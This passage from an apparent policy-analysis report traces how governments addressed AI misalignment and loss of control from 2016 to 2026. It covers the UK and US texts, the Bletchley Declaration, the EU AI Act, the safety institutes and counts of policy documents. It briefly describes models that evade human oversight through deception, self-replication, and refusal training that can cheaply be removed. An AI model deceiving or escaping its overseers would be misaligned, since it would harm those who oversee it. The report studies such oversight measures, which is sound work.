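An earlier passage in the strategy put the effects of existing systems first. It noted that predictions about AI had "perpetually remained 'about 20 years away'" and said that AI could change the world long before any system "wakes up". But it also took "the firm stance" that the government should take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer the technology in a "human-aligned direction". It added that concern about non-aligned systems was by no means confined to the fringes of the field. A footnote supported this with a 2016 article by Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, two prominent safety advocates,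 whose title says that they are worried about "existential risk", a phrase the strategy does not use in its own sentences on AGI.

They also don't fully meet the first of the ten demands. The government wrote of "extreme risks" and "catastrophic risks" but did not say that AI could kill as many people as a pandemic, let alone cause human extinction. In 2016, the White House had described the risks more graphically but recommended less.

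The strategy did come with actions on long-term risk:

- Within six months, the government would set up "horizon scanning functions" to make itself more aware of AI safety.
- The Office for AI, a small policy team, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks. This included checking how much technical expertise the government had.
- Over a year or more, officials would work with the security services, the military and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks.
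- Central government and the security agencies would consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue".

The strategy mentions misalignment but commits the government only to studying it. None of these commitments had a budget attached, and none would have changed what a company could build. The one binding legal power mentioned alongside them, the National Security and Investment Act, lets ministers intervene when someone buys a sensitive company. It addresses concerns about who owns a company rather than about the systems the company builds.

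Ten months later the UK government published a progress report, *National AI Strategy* (2022), also called the AI Action Plan. The report listed dozens of achievements, including a transparency standard for algorithms used by public bodies, a pilot of an AI standards hub and an £8.5 million research programme on AI ethics and regulation. It did not mention AGI, long-term safety, horizon scanning or catastrophic risk.

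This does not prove that officials had done nothing. Whittaker, writing for a law firm in *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, remarked that it was generally hard to match the plan's results to the strategy's actions. Civil servants may also have kept any work with the security agencies private. Still, the plan was an obvious place for a government proud of its work on long-term risk to report it. Without evidence of staff or money, the commitment cannot count as an institution.

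### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The United States moved from statements to legislation in December 2022, when the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had introduced it that June. Its scope was broader than AI safety. It required the government to assess dangers that could set back or destroy human civilisation and to plan for surviving them.

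*Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report explaining the bill, mentions AI only briefly. After listing weapons of mass destruction, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes, the committee named one "potential emerging risk", that technologies such as AI might be "abused" with catastrophic results. This concern is about misuse, and the committee did not discuss systems that escape human control.

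Its version of the bill gave the president 90 days to set up a committee of senior officials from across the government, and a year to send Congress a risk assessment, with a new one every ten years. Officials would then check whether the government could keep functioning in each kind of catastrophe, write a plan for meeting the population's basic needs and test it in a national exercise. The Congressional Budget Office found that the bill imposed no mandates on the private sector.

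Congress changed who would be in charge of the strategy before passing the bill. According to *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States*, the final law gave that responsibility to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It retained the bill's requirements for an assessment, an exercise and recommendations to Congress. The threats it covers include those from the use and development of emerging technologies, and the summary gives AI and engineered pandemics as examples.

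This is the only binding duty in these texts that concerns catastrophe, and it applies to the government, not to AI developers. The law led to an assessment of six hazards, including AI, which the research organisation RAND carried out for the Department of Homeland Security and published in October 2024.

### What close reading can establish

Official texts are good evidence of dates and wording. They establish that the American research plan raised misaligned AI five years before the British strategy, but not that it was the first to do so, since an unread older text may exist in another ministry or another language. Where drafts survive, they are also evidence of what politicians chose not to say. A draft of the European Parliament's resolution contained a warning about the survival of the human species, which the final version does not mention.

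Priority is much harder to judge from a text. In the Congressional Record (2022) for 11 October, the catastrophic risk bill is one subtitle of a long amendment that also dealt with electric vehicles in the federal fleet. The bill became law as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which many legislators supported for reasons unrelated to asteroids or AI. A vote for the act is therefore almost no evidence of what a senator thought of any one part. A sentence in a national strategy is also weak evidence, because one determined official can get it included and the next minister can ignore it. Budgets, staffing and follow-up reports are better signs of priority, and the British commitment gradually disappeared from them.

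By the start of 2023, governments had done very little to meet the ten demands. The American law and the 2016 White House report came nearest to meeting the first, official recognition that AI could cause a catastrophe. The second was public money for alignment research. Officials had called for research, but none of these texts set aside money for it. No government had met any of the other eight, which would have put frontier developers under supervision or limited what they could train.

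## Official texts and institutions of 2023

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The government published their joint statement that day under the title *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). In the passage that The National (2023) quoted, the group reported discussing risks that ranged from disinformation to "existential threats". Britain's 2021 AI strategy had not used the word "existential" in its own sentences on AGI.

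This counts as a mention on the adoption scale because the passage records a conversation and contains no promise to act on the threats. It appeared six days before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but the government didn't necessarily reach the idea independently, since the three executives signed that statement and may already have seen it.

### Speeches and reports

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July, according to the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*. António Guterres opened it with his *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death on a horrific scale, as Aitken (2023) reported for Fox News. He added that the technology's creators saw "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He also called for a new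 UN body on AI, according to VOA's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The meeting ended without a resolution.

In October Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, which published an interim report in December. The body covered AI governance in general, including how poorer countries could benefit from AI. It counts as an institution, but it could only make recommendations and fell far short of the international inspectorate in the seventh of the ten demands.

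In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*, presenting it as a warning from hundreds of developers and academics. But her "number one priority" was that AI should develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way". She asked legislators to finish the AI Act and proposed a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change. She also offered start-ups the use of European supercomputers to train their models, which would speed up development.

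Guterres and von der Leyen both attributed the gravest warning to other people, and a codebook needs a rule for attributed warnings. Counting them as mentions is reasonable, since both leaders wanted their audiences to take the warning seriously, but they are weaker evidence of what officials believed than a government's own assessment.

British ministers went further that autumn. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, repeated the extinction statement's wording at the UN General Assembly in September. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases. He also told people not to lose sleep over it and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

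The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in 2023. The paper concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out that future frontier systems could pose an existential threat if they were misaligned or inadequately controlled, though it noted that many experts thought this very unlikely. To pose such a threat, according to the paper, a model would need some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or finance, and would then have to use them while defeating people's countermeasures.

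The paper contains the most explicit official treatment of misalignment as an existential risk from 2023. It meets most of the first demand, that an official text acknowledge the possibility of such a risk. The paper was background analysis for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the following week and had no legal effect.

### Voluntary codes and China's rules

In July the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before releasing a new model, the companies would test it themselves and let outside experts test it. The tests would cover biological and cyber risks and whether the model could copy itself, or "self-replicate". The companies also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and to share information about risks with one another and governments.

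The testing commitment applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and each company could decide how much testing was enough. Eight more companies joined in September. The adoption scale records what governments do, and these promises came from companies, so the document counts as an official mention of the safety agenda.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, after talks called the Hiroshima Process. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) describes the code's eleven actions, which include assessing risks throughout a system's life, publicly reporting the system's limitations and securing it against theft. Self-replication is again among the risks to assess, alongside weapons and threats to democracy and human rights. Compliance was voluntary, and developers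 were to match their efforts to the risks.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced on 18 October, called on developers to make AI more predictable and ensure that it "always remains under human control", wording close to the ethical norms of 2021. It also supported discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. Much of the rest supported equal rights to develop AI and opposed technological monopolies, a clear reference to American restrictions on chip exports. The initiative counts as a mention, vaguer than the one in the British paper, because it described no way in which control might fail.

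China already had a binding rule by then. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August, required providers to assess their models' security and take responsibility for what the models produced. If a model generated illegal content, the provider had to notify the authorities, suspend the service and retrain or otherwise change the system. The measures could thus interrupt a model, but as Christodorescu and colleagues explain, the purpose was to stop content that broke censorship rules. The draft would have covered research too, but the final version applied only to services open to the public in mainland China.

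### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. The risks listed in its opening paragraph are fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and threats to national security. Loss of control appears only later, in a definition.

The definition is of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has learned from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health and safety. The drafters gave three examples of how a model might do this:

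- by making it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- by enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery of software flaws
- by allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or concealment

The last example does not specify who is evading human control. It could describe a model that deceives its own developers, which is what safety advocates fear, or one that helps a criminal hide from the police. The first reading is more natural because "human control" would be an odd phrase for police work and the order also covers models that replicate themselves. A careful coder would classify the example as loss of control and note the ambiguity.

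A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against dangerous uses. In an expert commentary published by the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre explained why the order includes such models. Companies often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with a few hundred dollars can train the refusals away, so the definition concerns what the model could do without them.

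Biden then gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. A company would have to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that process from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
- how the model had performed in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results

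The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The word "any" weakens the requirement considerably, because a company that had never tested for self-replication would have had no result to report.

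The definition was too vague for a company to know whether it was covered, so the order set interim thresholds. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster also had to report it if its machines were in one data centre, had very fast connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

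The figures for models and clusters fit together. At its theoretical maximum, the smallest reportable cluster would need

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

to train a reportable model, or about 12 days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of the maximum, so five weeks is more realistic. The government would therefore hear about most of the places where somebody could train such a model within a few months.

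Biden's reporting threshold probably didn't cover any model in 2023. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the threshold. The requirement was aimed at the next generation of models. A company could use a hundred times as much computation as Miotti and Wasil's proposed cap allowed before it had to file a report.

In the order, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreigner used their computers to train a large model, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. He justified these rules as protection against foreign hackers. The Future of Life Institute had called in April for cloud providers to identify all their customers, for safety reasons.

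The Energy Department was also to build tools for checking whether AI could assist with nuclear, biological, chemical and similar threats, and NIST was to support the creation of facilities where developers could test models. Neither instruction gave officials the right to examine a company's model without the company's consent.

The reporting requirement was the strongest measure from the safety agenda that any government put into effect in 2023. It partly meets the fourth demand, which was to register large models and report serious incidents. Companies could still train and release models without permission, and the order gave officials no power to stop them because of a poor test result.

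Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. At the end of 2023 the requirement bound only the Secretary of Commerce, who had until 28 January 2024 to impose it on companies. Congress had not voted on it, and a later president could cancel it alone, as Donald Trump did on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

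### The Bletchley Declaration

Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the British government published. Its first three paragraphs cover opportunities, human rights, fairness, privacy and bias. The fourth covers frontier AI and contains the three sentences that matter most for the safety agenda.

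In the Bletchley Declaration, governments wrote that substantial risks may come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The language is diplomatic, but it names misalignment as a source of danger separate from misuse. The governments said these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what AI models can do. They also saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the models' most significant capabilities.

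The word "unintentional" extends the possible catastrophe to accidents, which would include harm from a misaligned system. The governments did not define "catastrophic", so readers can take it to mean anything from a power cut to human extinction, depending on how seriously they take the idea of extinction. Neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the text.

The list of signatories is more remarkable than the wording. China and the United States both signed, as did India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, counts nine participants outside the G7, the OECD's AI principles and the Global Partnership on AI, the main international forums on AI. Endorsing a text on alignment was new for countries such as Rwanda and the Philippines. Russia did not sign, and New Zealand joined a year later.

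None of them took on a legal obligation. The verbs are "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve", and the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times between them. One of the five qualifies the central promise to identify, understand "and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. Companies had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and were encouraged to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, but they would have broken no rule by ignoring all of this.

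The governments made some commitments that could be checked later. They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They also backed a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. On the adoption scale, the declaration combines a commitment to cooperate and do research with a mention of misalignment and catastrophe.

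A smaller group went a little further on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They recognised the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. China, which had signed the broader declaration the day before, was not on this list. The statement did not make testing compulsory either.

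Delegates at the British government's summit were less worried about existing systems than the warnings of that spring might suggest. According to a summit readout quoted by CSIS, current models are "relatively easily controlled" and "do not present an existential risk". That is compatible with a fear of future systems, and the delegates agreed to work out which decisions people should never hand over to AI. But although the summit was convened specifically to discuss frontier AI, no official text from it stated that AI might end humanity.

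The American vice president, Kamala Harris, questioned the emphasis on distant dangers in a speech that week at the US embassy in London. She described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" CSIS reports that civil society groups shared the complaint, and that most of those who came to London for the summit had to gather at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley Park.

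In the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British government called the declaration a "landmark agreement". The declaration fell short of even the result that Miotti and Wasil had described in advance as adequate. In it, the governments acknowledged a catastrophic risk but not a risk of extinction, and they didn't discuss limits on scaling.

### The EU AI Act

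On 8 December negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 draft had regulated AI according to its use, so that software for sorting job applications faced stricter rules than a spam filter. That approach works poorly for general-purpose models, which have no single use. The agreement added separate rules for these models, with stricter rules for any that posed "systemic risk".

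The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the stricter duties. Providers would have to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and conduct adversarial testing (much the same as red-teaming). They would also have to report serious incidents to the Commission, ensure cybersecurity and report on energy efficiency.

According to a Commission Q&A, reproduced as EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the stricter duties would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because models trained with more computation tend to be more powerful. The Commission expected this threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. It was a tenth of the American threshold and low enough to cover models already in use.

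The Commission said in broad terms that powerful models could cause "serious accidents", be misused for far-reaching cyberattacks, or spread harmful biases across many applications. It gave a model's degree of autonomy as one reason to place it under the stricter rules. Neither its account of systemic risk nor the Parliament's refers to misalignment or loss of control.

At the end of 2023, the AI Act was a commitment with agreed contents, but it was not yet law. The Parliament and member states still had to adopt it formally, and lawyers and diplomats were still writing the details. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the member states' announcement of the deal, did not link to the final compromise text until 2 February 2024. The Act became binding later, and not every clause of the final version can be dated to the December deal.

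The December list of duties for models with systemic risk included energy reporting. *Article 55* of the final Act contains the other duties, but energy consumption moved to an annex on technical documentation. More importantly, the final Act contains a passage on misalignment that the December announcements had not mentioned.

*Recital 110* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the exact phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, and to models that copy themselves or train other models. Like von der Leyen, the legislators attributed these concerns to others, presenting them as risks that "international approaches have so far identified". A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law's purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself.

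Four official texts mentioned self-replication within a year: the White House commitments, the G7 code, Biden's order and a European law. Their drafters were plainly reading each other's work, so the texts are better evidence that the idea spread quickly among officials than that four governments examined it separately.

The largest harm Recital 110 describes is a chain reaction that damages a whole city, community or field of activity, which is far smaller than a disaster affecting the whole human species. The legal definition of systemic risk is broader and extends to society as a whole.

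Under *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can contest this presumption, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable. The Commission may change the threshold as technology improves, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties in Article 55 began to apply a year later.

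The Act requires much more of developers than Biden's order does. They must carry out evaluations, not just report any they have done, and they must reduce the risks they find. The final text also allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, which is half of the "kill switch" in the eighth demand. It does not include the other half, a power to stop a training run.

The Act also applies later in a model's life than Biden's order, which required companies to report planned training. According to EuPC's copy of the Commission's answers, the Act exempts research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market, as well as systems used only for military or national security purposes. A company worried about penalties would therefore focus mainly on the products it sells. Many safety advocates are at least as worried about powerful models that a company has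 trained and uses internally but has not released.

Article 55 also doesn't require independent evaluators, so the fifth demand remained unmet. Companies may show that they comply by following a code of practice, which made the code, not yet written in 2023, almost as important as the law.

### The British and American safety institutes

Britain announced a task force on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about the dangers of "God-like AI", became its chair in June. At the Bletchley summit, Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute, which the government described as the first state-backed body devoted to the safety of advanced AI.

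The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, do its own research and share information with other governments and the public. Loss of control was one of four priorities for its evaluations, alongside misuse, effects on society and the security of the systems. The government also planned to fund the institute at the task force's 2024–25 level every year until 2030, provided it still needed that much.

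Britain's institute largely met the second demand, for public money for research on alignment and control, though the £100 million also had to cover a good deal of other work. The third demand was for a national body with both expertise and legal power, and Britain supplied only the expertise. The government stated that the institute was not a regulator. It could not make a company hand over a model, and companies still decided whether to release one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access in June, but they could still choose what to show and when.

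Harris announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, during the week of the summit. It would be part of NIST, inside the Commerce Department, and would write standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide places for researchers to test models. Biden's order had just assigned much of this work to NIST.

The American institute had no dedicated budget when it was founded and no director until February 2024. Congress provided up to $10 million that March, much less than the British institute's funding. NIST has no authority to regulate AI companies, so the institute depended on their cooperation. At the end of 2023 it was still mostly a commitment, though some NIST employees had started on the work.

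### Whether any of this confronts extinction

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, accept that politicians were "waking up" to the threat of human extinction from AI, and cite Dowden's speech as proof. But they argue that the regulation that followed dealt piecemeal with matters such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination. They write that Biden's order "fell far short" of the threat because it addressed only issues such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs, and that the AI Act "does not directly confront the fundamental risk of human extinction".

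The word "extinction" appears in speeches and the idea in a British background paper, but neither the AI Act nor the reporting clauses of Biden's order require anyone to assess or prevent it. The article by Druzin et al. is right about this, but its account of the order is too narrow. It omits the clauses on weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and evading human control, which are closest to the AI safety agenda. It also states that the AI Act does not address the risk of a system escaping human control, overlooking Recital 110. Druzin signed the extinction statement, and the article argues that international law already obliges states to act, a case that is easier to make if states have done nothing.

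Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) see the same years very differently. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, found many of the claims speculative, and worry that the idea is already "materializing in policy decisions" and drawing attention away from present harms. But their evidence that it is shaping policy is thin. They cite von der Leyen's quotation of the extinction statement, Bengio's later role in drafting the European code of practice, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed, and the closeness of some technology billionaires to the Trump administration. None of these is a rule about extinction. Recital 110 and the order's definition would have been stronger evidence.

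Much of the disagreement comes from treating extinction and loss of control as one subject. A duty to test whether a model can escape oversight makes sense whether one fears extinction or a runaway program in a bank. Officials could therefore adopt the test without settling the argument about extinction, and the wording of the 2023 texts suggests they did. Druzin and colleagues would answer that a safeguard designed for a bank may be far too weak for the worst case, and nothing in these texts shows that anyone had checked whether it would be strong enough.

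### The texts by level of adoption

The levels below are as of 31 December 2023, except for the final AI Act. Where a text contains several proposals, the table gives the highest level reached by any part relevant to the safety agenda.

| Instrument | Relevant wording | Force | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statement with AI companies, May | "existential threats" among the risks discussed | None | Mention |
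| Guterres at the Security Council, July | Creators warn of "catastrophic and existential risks" | None | Mention |
| White House commitments, July | Tests for self-replication | Voluntary, for companies | Mention |
| China's interim measures, August | Illegal content; nothing on loss of control | Binding | None for the safety agenda |
| Von der Leyen's speech, September | Quotes the extinction statement | None | Mention |
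| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, October | AI "always remains under human control" | None | Mention |
| UK Government Office for Science paper, October | Existential threat from misaligned AI cannot be ruled out | None | Mention |
| UN advisory body, October | AI governance in general | Advisory | Institution, with a much broader purpose |
| G7 code of conduct, October | Assessment of self-replication and weapons risks | Voluntary, for companies | Mention |
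| Executive Order 14110, October | Evasion of human control; self-replication | Binding on officials; reports from companies to follow in 2024 | Binding duty |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | "catastrophic" harm; control and alignment | Political promise | Commitment |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November | Evaluations for loss of control | No power over companies | Institution |
| US AI Safety Institute, November | Standards and testing of AI models | No power over companies | Commitment |
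| AI Act, provisional deal, December | "serious accidents"; systemic risk | Not yet law | Commitment |
| AI Act, final text, 2024 | Control and alignment, in a recital | Law; duties on systemic risk from August 2025 | Binding duty |

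## Counts across large collections of policy documents

Counts across hundreds of policy documents, most of them obscure, give a better idea of how often AI safety concerns come up in ordinary legislation and administration than close reading of the best-known texts of 2023 does.

### The AGORA archive

Several recent counts use AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities launched in July 2024. It began with 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of which were U.S. federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. By March 2026 it held more than 1,000, still mostly American.

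Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that a document must deal "directly and substantively" with AI to be included in the archive. This rules out the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even though it bears on discrimination by algorithms, but allows an agency's guidance on applying the Act to AI. Screeners also leave out documents that mention AI only in passing or in a preamble, such as the "findings of Congress" in many bills. They split large acts, such as the annual defence authorisation act, into a separate entry for each part that concerns AI, so a single vote in Congress can add many documents. AGORA collects laws, regulations, standards and similar texts, so it would not include a prime minister's speech about extinction.

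A human annotator reads each document in full and decides which of 77 codes apply, and a second annotator checks the result. In a test on 21 documents, separate pairs of annotators reached 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa that works better for rare categories. Agreement on individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1. The risk codes follow a NIST framework and have broad headings such as safety, security and bias, so they are of little use for finding references to misalignment.

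### A language model as coder

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, has added a finer classification. Its taxonomy divides AI risks into 24 types, one of which is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives every document in AGORA a score for each type:

| Score | Label | What the document contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No coverage | No mention of the risk |
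| 2 | Minimal coverage | A mention of no more than a few sentences, without specific measures |
| 3 | Good coverage | Explicit measures against the risk with clear procedures, usually a paragraph or more |

The document has to address the risk itself. For instance, a bill that creates an oversight board does not cover "governance failure" unless it describes how such a board might fail.

Minimal coverage roughly corresponds to a mention on the adoption scale, but good coverage doesn't match any level on it, because a detailed bill that died in committee gets the same coverage score of 3 as a law in force.

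*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's pilot test of the method. According to CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs AGORA, the group compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose the model that did best. Misalignment appears in about 5.6% of federal documents, so six drawn at random would have had about a 70% chance of including none that mentioned it (0.944⁶ ≈ 0.71). The test may therefore have shown very little about how well the model recognises misalignment.

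The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the public version of the data, describes the patterns as indicative and reports that a systematic validation study is still under way. The group also found that its model tends to record a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance. On one version of its dashboard, the group warned that the model applied "governance failure" so inaccurately that nobody should rely on that count.

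Over-counting distorts the figures for rare topics the most. Suppose that 25 documents in a collection of 684 discuss misalignment, and the model finds them all but also wrongly marks 2% of the other 659. It would add 13 false cases and report a total of 38, about 50% more than the true figure. The same error rate would inflate the count for a topic that appears in 325 documents by only about 2%.

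### What 684 federal documents contain

The most detailed count comes from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They took the MIT scores for 684 federal documents whose last major activity, such as introduction or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each risk they reported how many documents mentioned it and how many of those reached good coverage. Ten of the 24 risks give a fair picture:

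| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
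| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 |
| Misalignment | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 |
| Risks from many interacting AI systems | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |

Misalignment ties for seventeenth among the 24 risks, level with environmental harm and toxic content. Only ten documents, 1.5% of the total, contain substantive measures against it. The count of 38 may be too high, because the MIT definition includes systems that act against "ethical standards" as well as those that pursue goals their designers did not intend.

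In comparison, 123 documents mention dangerous capabilities, more than three times as many, and 40 contain measures. This category includes deception and self-proliferation, which worry people who fear losing control of AI, but also weapons development and cyber-offence. Its definition covers harm caused by malicious people, a misaligned system or an ordinary failure. The count therefore mixes misuse with misalignment, and separating the two requires going back to the texts.

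The taxonomy has no category for loss of control as such. The similar-sounding "Loss of human agency and autonomy" is largely about people handing decisions to machines and losing the habit of making their own. The count for weapons is also slightly uncertain. The descriptions of weapons and fraud are swapped in an appendix, so the right number might be the 160 listed for fraud.

Security vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone break into or tamper with an AI system, appear in nearly half of the documents, which is unsurprising because 415 of the 684 deal with national security. Hung and colleagues also point out that risks with an established place in regulation, such as privacy and security, get more attention. Drafters can borrow from decades of computer security rules to protect AI systems from hackers, but they have no such model for a clause on misalignment.

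The count gives every document equal weight, so a major executive order affects the percentages no more than a section on research fellowships in flood forecasting, included because it lists AI as a possible research topic. Many of the 684 documents had no reason to discuss misalignment, and the 5.6% share would be higher among those that deal with general-purpose models. The study does not report that share.

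### Bills, laws and dates

The 684 documents include both proposals and laws, which the study counts alike. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classed the vast majority of AGORA's documents as hard law, meaning texts that impose enforceable obligations or would do so if passed. Of those, 43% were enacted, 46% were defunct, and the rest were still pending. The table therefore does not show that there are 38 federal laws on misalignment.

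The MIT dashboards can narrow the count to enacted documents. They list filters for legislative status, jurisdiction and issuing authority, but not for date. AGORA's interface can find documents by period, and its bulk download, Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), contains the text and metadata of every entry. A researcher could therefore match the MIT scores to dates and produce a count for the end of 2023.

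The published figures cover six years, two of them after 2023, and include whatever Congress and the agencies wrote in response to the events of that year. A count that stopped on 31 December 2023 would miss some of the reaction to that spring's campaigns, because legislation is slow. Several of the enacted documents took more than a year to get from proposal to law, and one took 664 days.

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) uses the human annotators' codes to examine 147 enactments on AI by Congress between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them sections of defence authorisation acts. Congress mainly ordered studies and assessments, supported research and training, and brought officials and companies together. Very few enactments placed concrete requirements on AI systems.

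Safety was the third most common risk in these laws, after security and reliability. The category includes both a review of defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, which are a concern of safety advocates, and military vehicles that must navigate without GPS. Counting "safety" in acts of Congress is therefore nearly useless for measuring the safety agenda. Few of the laws impose any requirements, so probably few of the ten documents with measures on misalignment are acts of Congress.

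### Other governments and other samples

American states seem to have similar priorities. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research papers on human–computer interaction, using the same MIT taxonomy. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers, and overreliance on AI came up in 27% of the reports and 32% of the papers. The committees gave significantly less attention than the researchers did to unlikely but very harmful scenarios.

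The contrast is sharper in Africa. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read national AI strategies. Their introduction counts twelve countries with strategies, but the table lists thirteen. They thought the collection too small and varied for computer methods, so they read every document in full and rated it by hand.

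All thirteen strategies heavily emphasize economic development. On safety, which here includes ethics and general risk management, six rated low and only Nigeria's and Morocco's rated high. The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of what they call structural risks, which include misaligned systems, the concentration of power and the erosion of democratic accountability. Morocco's strategy went furthest in discussing the dangers of advanced AI.

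Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which includes a sentence on control and alignment. Their own documents suggest that signing it was weak evidence of their concerns at home. Scores can also depend on the type of document. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety while its speeches scored low, perhaps because official strategies, unlike speeches to investors, are expected to have a chapter on risk. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often promise more than a government can carry out.

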